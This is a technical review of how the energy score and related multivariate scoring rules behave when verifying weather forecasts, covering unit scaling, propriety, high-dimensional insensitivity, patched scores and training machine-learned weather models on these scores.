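Comparing a forecast with a shuffled ensemble only shows whether the forecast dependence is better than none. Yi and Seo use a stricter comparison for their forecasts of five weather variables. They leave each variable's variance unchanged and replace the predicted correlations with either zeros or constant correlations estimated from past errors. They then rescore the forecasts with the logarithmic, energy and variogram scores. If the predicted correlations do not score better than the constant ones, the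 model has learned nothing about how dependence changes with the weather.

Reporting several scores has become common. For example, *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* applies separate Diebold–Mariano tests to the energy score, the variogram score and a version of the Dawid–Sebastiani score. If a forecast improves the variogram score but not the energy score, its dependence may be better while its means are worse. A verifier can check this with the CRPS of each component.

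## How does the energy score behave for large fields and for variables in different units?

The distance in the energy score adds up squared differences across components, so a component with a much larger spread than the others contributes most of the distance. If the components have different units, the choice of units determines which spread is largest and can change which forecaster scores best.

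### An example with temperature and pressure

Suppose the temperature at a station turns out to be 10 °C and the air pressure 1010 hectopascals. Forecaster A issues the ensemble (9, 1012), (10, 1016) and (11, 1020), which has the right mean temperature but a mean pressure 6 hectopascals too high. Forecaster B issues (14, 1008), (16, 1010) and (18, 1012), which has the right mean pressure but a mean temperature 6 degrees too high. In the last row of the table, the verifier first divides temperatures by 4 °C and pressures by 10 hectopascals, which are the standard deviations of past observations at this station.

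| Scale | Energy score of A | Energy score of B | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees and pascals | 422.2 | 46.5 | B |
| Degrees and hectopascals | 4.26 | 4.98 | A |
| Standard deviations | 0.44 | 1.27 | A |

With pressure in pascals, A's energy score equals the CRPS of A's pressure forecast to four digits, so the temperature has practically no influence on it.

The mean squared distance between two independent draws is twice the total variance, so a component's share of the variance is a good guide to its influence. With the standard deviations above, pressure has more than 99.99 per cent of the total variance in pascals, 86 per cent in hectopascals and 6 per cent in kilopascals, so each choice of unit implies a weighting of the variables.

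Landry and colleagues report separate energy scores for four variables at 122 stations in the French Alps. Their best model scored 69.2 for relative humidity in per cent, 10.7 for temperature, 9.5 for wind speed and 2.8 for precipitation, so a joint score of the raw values would have depended almost entirely on humidity.

Even when all the variables share a unit, those that vary more can have more influence on the energy score. If the wind has a standard deviation of 6 metres per second on a ridge and 1 in a valley, the ridge accounts for 97 per cent of their combined variance. Pic and colleagues warn that, for this reason, some regions may influence a score for a whole wind field more than others.

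### Scaling the components

The simplest remedy is to divide each component by its standard deviation in past observations. *Score-optimized copula coupling* does this for temperature and wind speed at 24 German stations, using means and standard deviations from the training period. It fits and scores the forecasts on the same scaled values.

Another remedy is to scale with the whole covariance matrix of past observations, which gives the Mahalanobis distance used in *Energy-Tweedie*. This also removes the correlations between components and magnifies combinations that rarely vary. Suppose two neighbouring stations have standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.95. Their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so an error in the difference counts far more after the change of coordinates. A forecaster who treats the stations as independent has an expected energy score 5.4 per cent above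 that of the true forecast in the original coordinates, and 51 per cent above it in the new ones. (A larger relative loss does not by itself make the error easier to detect.)

But the scaling also magnifies measurement error, which may account for most of the small differences between neighbouring stations. The matrix has no inverse if there are more components than past cases.

A verifier can also weight each squared difference, for example to make wind count more than temperature at an airport. A weight of 4 has the same effect as doubling the component. On a global grid, weights proportional to the area that each point represents prevent the closely spaced points near the poles from dominating the score.

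One can also score each variable separately and add the scores, but the sum does not penalise wrong dependence between the variables. Scale still matters, because variables with larger scores have more influence on the total. Landry and colleagues therefore normalise their variables before scoring them, and also replace each wind speed and precipitation value x with log(1 + x).

### What keeps a scaled score proper

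Pic and colleagues prove that a proper score stays proper if the verifier applies the same fixed transformation to the forecast and the outcome before scoring. This holds because transforming the true distribution gives the true distribution of the transformed outcome. A strictly proper score stays strictly proper if the transformation never maps two different outcomes to the same value. Rescaling by fixed factors, multiplying by an invertible matrix, applying positive weights and taking logarithms all meet this condition. A weight of zero does not, because errors in that component no longer affect the score.

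The rule fails if the scale depends on the forecast. Suppose a verifier divides the CRPS of a normal forecast by the forecast's own standard deviation. The true forecast scores 0.564 on average, but one with twice the correct standard deviation scores 0.328, and still wider forecasts do even better.

A subtler problem arises when the scale is calculated from the outcomes in the test period. *Multivariate probabilistic forecasting using Bayesian model averaging and copulas* (2012) does this for weather variables because their values differ by several orders of magnitude. An extreme outcome then increases the scale, which reduces the penalty for failing to predict it, so the score is not exactly proper. As with skill scores, the effect shrinks as the number of cases grows, and calculating the scale from earlier observations avoids it.

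Multiplying the score by a weight that depends on the outcome also makes it improper. If a storm has a 20 per cent chance and the verifier counts stormy cases four times, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a 50 per cent chance, because 4 × 0.2 equals 1 × 0.8. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) describes proper ways to emphasise extreme outcomes. One is to replace every value below a threshold with the threshold, in both the forecast and the outcome, before computing the energy score. The resulting score is proper but not strictly proper, since it does not distinguish between values below the threshold.

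### What happens as the number of components grows

Suppose all components are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. The mean distance between two draws grows with the square root of the number of components, but the standard deviation of the distance stays close to 1.

| Components | Mean distance between two draws | Standard deviation of the distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.77 | 0.93 | 52% |
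| 100 | 14.1 | 1.00 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 141 | 1.00 | 0.7% |

With 10,000 components, all members of an ensemble are almost equally far from one another. The mean distance is therefore nearly the square root of the mean squared distance, which depends only on the means and the total variance. As a result, a forecast with the right mean vector and total variance has almost the same expected energy score as the true distribution, even if it has the wrong dependence between components or assigns the variance to the wrong components.

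*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) proves this for the energy distance, whose leading term is zero exactly when the means and total variances agree. According to *High-dimensional Change-point Detection Using Generalized Homogeneity Metrics* (2021), a test based on the energy distance has only trivial power when they agree, meaning that it rejects no more often than it would by chance. Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, similarly found that for small and medium samples, tests based on the energy distance mainly detect differences in the means and variances of the separate components. Tests based on city-block distance can detect any difference in the components' separate distributions, but not in their dependence.

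Small-scale structure has little effect for the same reason. Suppose ripples a few grid points wide contribute 5 per cent of the variance at every point of a normally distributed field. An otherwise perfect forecast that leaves out the ripples has an average CRPS only 0.016 per cent worse than that of the true distribution. If all distances are nearly equal, the relative loss in the energy score of the whole field is about the same. But if one could score the ripples alone, this forecast would be a point forecast of no ripples, and its expected energy score would be 41 per cent worse than that of the true distribution.

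Real fields are less extreme because neighbouring points vary together. The effective number of independent components is the squared total variance divided by the sum of all squared covariances, including each component's covariance with itself. For a 20 × 20 grid on which the correlation falls as exp(−distance/3), it is about 34 rather than 400. When dependence is strong, the distances remain unequal and the score responds more to it. This is why ignoring a perfect correlation worsens the score by up to 14.8 per cent even with very many components.

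The energy score also grows with the size of the field. Scores from networks with different numbers of stations are easier to compare after dividing each by the square root of the number of stations.

### Computing costs

The 645-component wind-power case that took Pinson and Tastu more than 12 hours in 2013 would be quick today. Computing the distances requires about 310 million squared differences, which take a modern processor less than a second. Preparing to sample from a different 645-component normal distribution for each hour of the data takes roughly 8 × 10¹¹ operations, or under a minute on a modern desktop processor with good software.

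*Score-optimized copula coupling* gives current running times for a much heavier task. The search looks for the best way to pair up 50 ensemble members across 129 stations and recalculates the average energy score after each of 50,000 trial changes. Each change affects one station and two members, so only 96 distances per day need updating. With 30 days of training data, the search took 1.8 seconds on one thread of a desktop processor. A version that used all the historical data took almost six minutes.

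For eight members on a global grid of 40,000 points, the full double sum takes about 1.4 million squared differences. The small number of members is a more serious limit than the amount of computation. Landry and colleagues doubt that very small ensembles can describe distributions with very many components.

### Scoring parts of the outcome and adding the results

A verifier can transform a large field into smaller or simpler quantities, score each of them and add the results, instead of scoring the field as one vector. Pic and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of proper scores is proper if no weight is negative. If one of the scores with a positive weight is strictly proper, so is the sum.

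The patched energy score applies this to a grid by averaging the energy score over all small squares of neighbouring points. Patches of a single point give the average CRPS, and a patch as large as the grid gives the ordinary energy score. Each patch has few components, so the distances within it vary more and dependence between neighbours has a larger effect on the score.

Pic and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid. The true field had a correlation of exp(−distance/3), and four wrong forecasts differed from it only in dependence. Two had a correlation range of 1 or 5 instead of 3, and the other two were too rough or too smooth. With 500 outcomes and 100 members, the ordinary energy score did not significantly separate the true forecast from those with the wrong smoothness. The patched energy score separated it from all four at every patch size tested, and smaller patches worked better.

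The variogram score was more sensitive than the patched energy score, and a new power-variation score was more sensitive still, especially to smoothness. The power-variation score uses four neighbouring points at a time, adding two diagonally opposite values and subtracting the other two. But it covers only the smallest scales, so it cannot detect errors in long-range dependence.

They also compared methods for forecasting wind speed five days ahead on a grid over central Europe, using 1,045 forecasts. The raw ensemble had 11 members. Two post-processed versions had the same corrected distribution at each grid point but ordered the values differently. Ensemble copula coupling copies the order of the raw members, and the Schaake shuffle copies the order of past wind fields. The table gives the skill of both versions relative to the raw ensemble.

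| Score | Ensemble copula coupling | Schaake shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, whole grid | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Energy score, 3 × 3 patches | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| Power-variation score, p = 0.5 | −18.6% | 9.9% |

The energy score of the whole grid favours ensemble copula coupling, although the method's small-scale structure is worse than that of the raw ensemble. Pic and colleagues conclude that ensemble copula coupling is better at long range and the Schaake shuffle at short range.

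Averaging over patches also ignores dependence between points too far apart to share a patch. Suppose three points in a row are scored in the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), the first and third always have the same value, and the second is independent of them. A forecast that has the correct distribution at each point but treats all three as independent is then correct for both pairs, so its expected score is the same as that of the true distribution. Adding a small multiple of the energy score for the whole field makes the sum strictly proper.

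### Displaced events

Patches can also help when a forecast puts an event in slightly the wrong place. A score that compares point by point penalises such a forecast twice, once where the event occurred and once where the forecast put it, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Forecasting no event may then score better.

To study such effects, Skok and Pic (2026) built 31 artificial fields along a line of 101 points in *A Dataset of One-Dimensional Idealized Probabilistic Fields*. In their examples, the outcome rises smoothly by 20 units above a constant level of 50. They scored 1,000-member ensembles whose values at different points were almost perfectly correlated.

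| Forecast | Average CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the right place | 2.44 | 25.2 |
| No rise, but extra uncertainty in the right place | 4.25 | 57.8 |
| No rise, but extra uncertainty 25 points away | 4.95 | 62.8 |
| Rise 25 points away | 5.98 | 82.4 |
| Dip instead of a rise, 50 points away | 6.69 | 80.4 |
| Rise 50 points away | 6.81 | 91.9 |

The two scores gave the same ranking of five forecasts that differed in their spread. Here the rankings are almost identical, except that the energy score ranks the distant dip above the nearer rise, which is 25 points away. With the dip, the outcome is on average above the forecast both where the rise occurs and where the forecast puts the dip. The members move up and down as a whole, so some of them lie close to the outcome everywhere. With the nearer rise, the outcome is above the forecast in one place and below it in the other,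 so no such shift helps.

Adding noise by shifting the forecast at a random fifth of the points raised the energy score by 78 per cent and the average CRPS by only 37 per cent. Both scores were still subject to the double penalty, since a forecast that displaced a rise by more than about 15 points scored worse than a forecast of no rise.

### Forecasts optimised for the energy score

One can also adjust a forecasting method to minimize its energy score. *Score-optimized copula coupling* does this for the dependence between stations. It first corrects the ensemble at each station separately, then swaps the values of two randomly chosen members at one station and keeps the swap if a combination of the energy and variogram scores improves. The tests used 48-hour forecasts for Germany from April to December 2016, with 129 stations for wind speed and 69 for temperature.

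The optimised forecasts improved the energy score by 1.1 to 2.0 per cent and the variogram score by 5.5 to 8.0 per cent over the best existing method, a version of the Schaake shuffle that selects suitable past dates. These are the scores that the method optimises. None of the variants did significantly better for temperature on a version of the Dawid–Sebastiani score.

The same study shows how strongly the forecasts at individual stations influence the energy score. For wind speed, corrected forecasts with no dependence between stations had a better energy score than the raw ensemble (15.2 against 15.9), but the raw ensemble had the better variogram score.

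But the energy score clearly detected the missing dependence when the compared forecasts had the same corrected distribution at each station. For wind speed, removing the dependence made the energy score 9.3 per cent worse and the variogram score 27.3 per cent worse than with the Schaake shuffle, but the Diebold–Mariano statistic was 103 for the energy score and only 42 for the variogram score. For the much smaller gains from optimisation, the statistics were 13 to 29 for the energy score and 50 to 56 for the variogram score. So neither score was more sensitive in every comparison, even with 129 components.

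Landry and colleagues trained one version of their network on the energy score of each station's 42-hour time series and another on the CRPS of each hour. The two had nearly the same CRPS in the test year, 2024. The version trained on the energy score had a better energy score across the stations, by 0.6 to 0.9 per cent for temperature, humidity and wind and by 3.8 per cent for precipitation.

The time series differed more. In an example for Zermatt, training on the CRPS gave very smooth precipitation forecasts whose members stayed in nearly the same order from hour to hour, like a set of quantiles. This can happen because the CRPS is computed separately for each hour, so it does not penalise unrealistic changes between hours. Training on the energy score gave more varied and realistic members, although they still varied too little from hour to hour.

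*MUNDO* (2026), a model that adds fine detail to coarse time series, also trains on the energy score. It notes that strict propriety guarantees the right optimum only if the model can represent every distribution, so the guarantee does not cover a restricted model trained on limited data. It therefore also tests adding training terms for the variogram score and for the strength of variation at each scale.

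### Global weather models trained on different scores

Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, compared training scores for AIFS-CRPS, a machine-learned global model that originally used the CRPS. They trained three versions on the same weather data from 1979 to 2020, at a resolution of about one degree. The versions differed only in the score:

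- The first used the CRPS at each grid point. It was a mixture of 95 per cent fair and 5 per cent usual CRPS, because the fair score does not constrain the last member once all the others match the outcome.
- The second used the fair energy score of the whole global field.
- The third used a graph energy score, which scores each grid point together with its 16 nearest neighbours and averages over all points. It works like a patched score but does not need a rectangular grid. They added 0.1 times the global energy score to keep the total strictly proper.

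All three computed the scores separately for each weather variable, so no distance combined different units. None of them directly penalised wrong dependence between variables.

In tests on eight-member forecasts for 2022, the models did not differ noticeably outside the tropics. In the tropics, the model trained on the graph energy score did best, and the one trained on the global energy score did somewhat worse than the one trained on the CRPS. The ranking was the same when the forecasts were verified with the energy score or the graph energy score instead of the CRPS, so it does not simply reflect a model's advantage when verified with the score it was trained on.

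In a second experiment they trained twelve smaller models and examined how much the forecasts varied at each spatial scale, from large weather systems to the smallest that the grid can represent. Both the CRPS and the global energy score constrained small-scale variation poorly, and the energy score had no advantage. This is consistent with the ripple example, where leaving out small-scale variation adds about the same small penalty to both scores.

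The other models used scores that separate the scales, and all of them produced more realistic fields. One approach smooths the field over about 100, 200, 400 and 800 kilometres, takes the differences between successive versions and scores each resulting band. Another splits the field into waves of different lengths and scores those. Two scores seemed slightly better than the rest at small scales. One adds the CRPS of the differences between neighbouring points, and the other adds the CRPS of the strength of each wave.

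The weights for the different scales and variables mattered at least as much as the method of separating scales. Small-scale variation in geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure surfaces, is much weaker than in wind, so it hardly affects the total without a larger weight. Adding a wave-based score without such weights helped, but less than the band method, while adding it with weights gave very similar results to the band method. Lang and colleagues used the data to set only the order of magnitude of the weights and did not tune them.

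They caution that they used small models, a coarse grid and short training. Scale-aware scores might matter less for larger models trained for longer, but realistic small-scale structure is harder to achieve at higher resolution.
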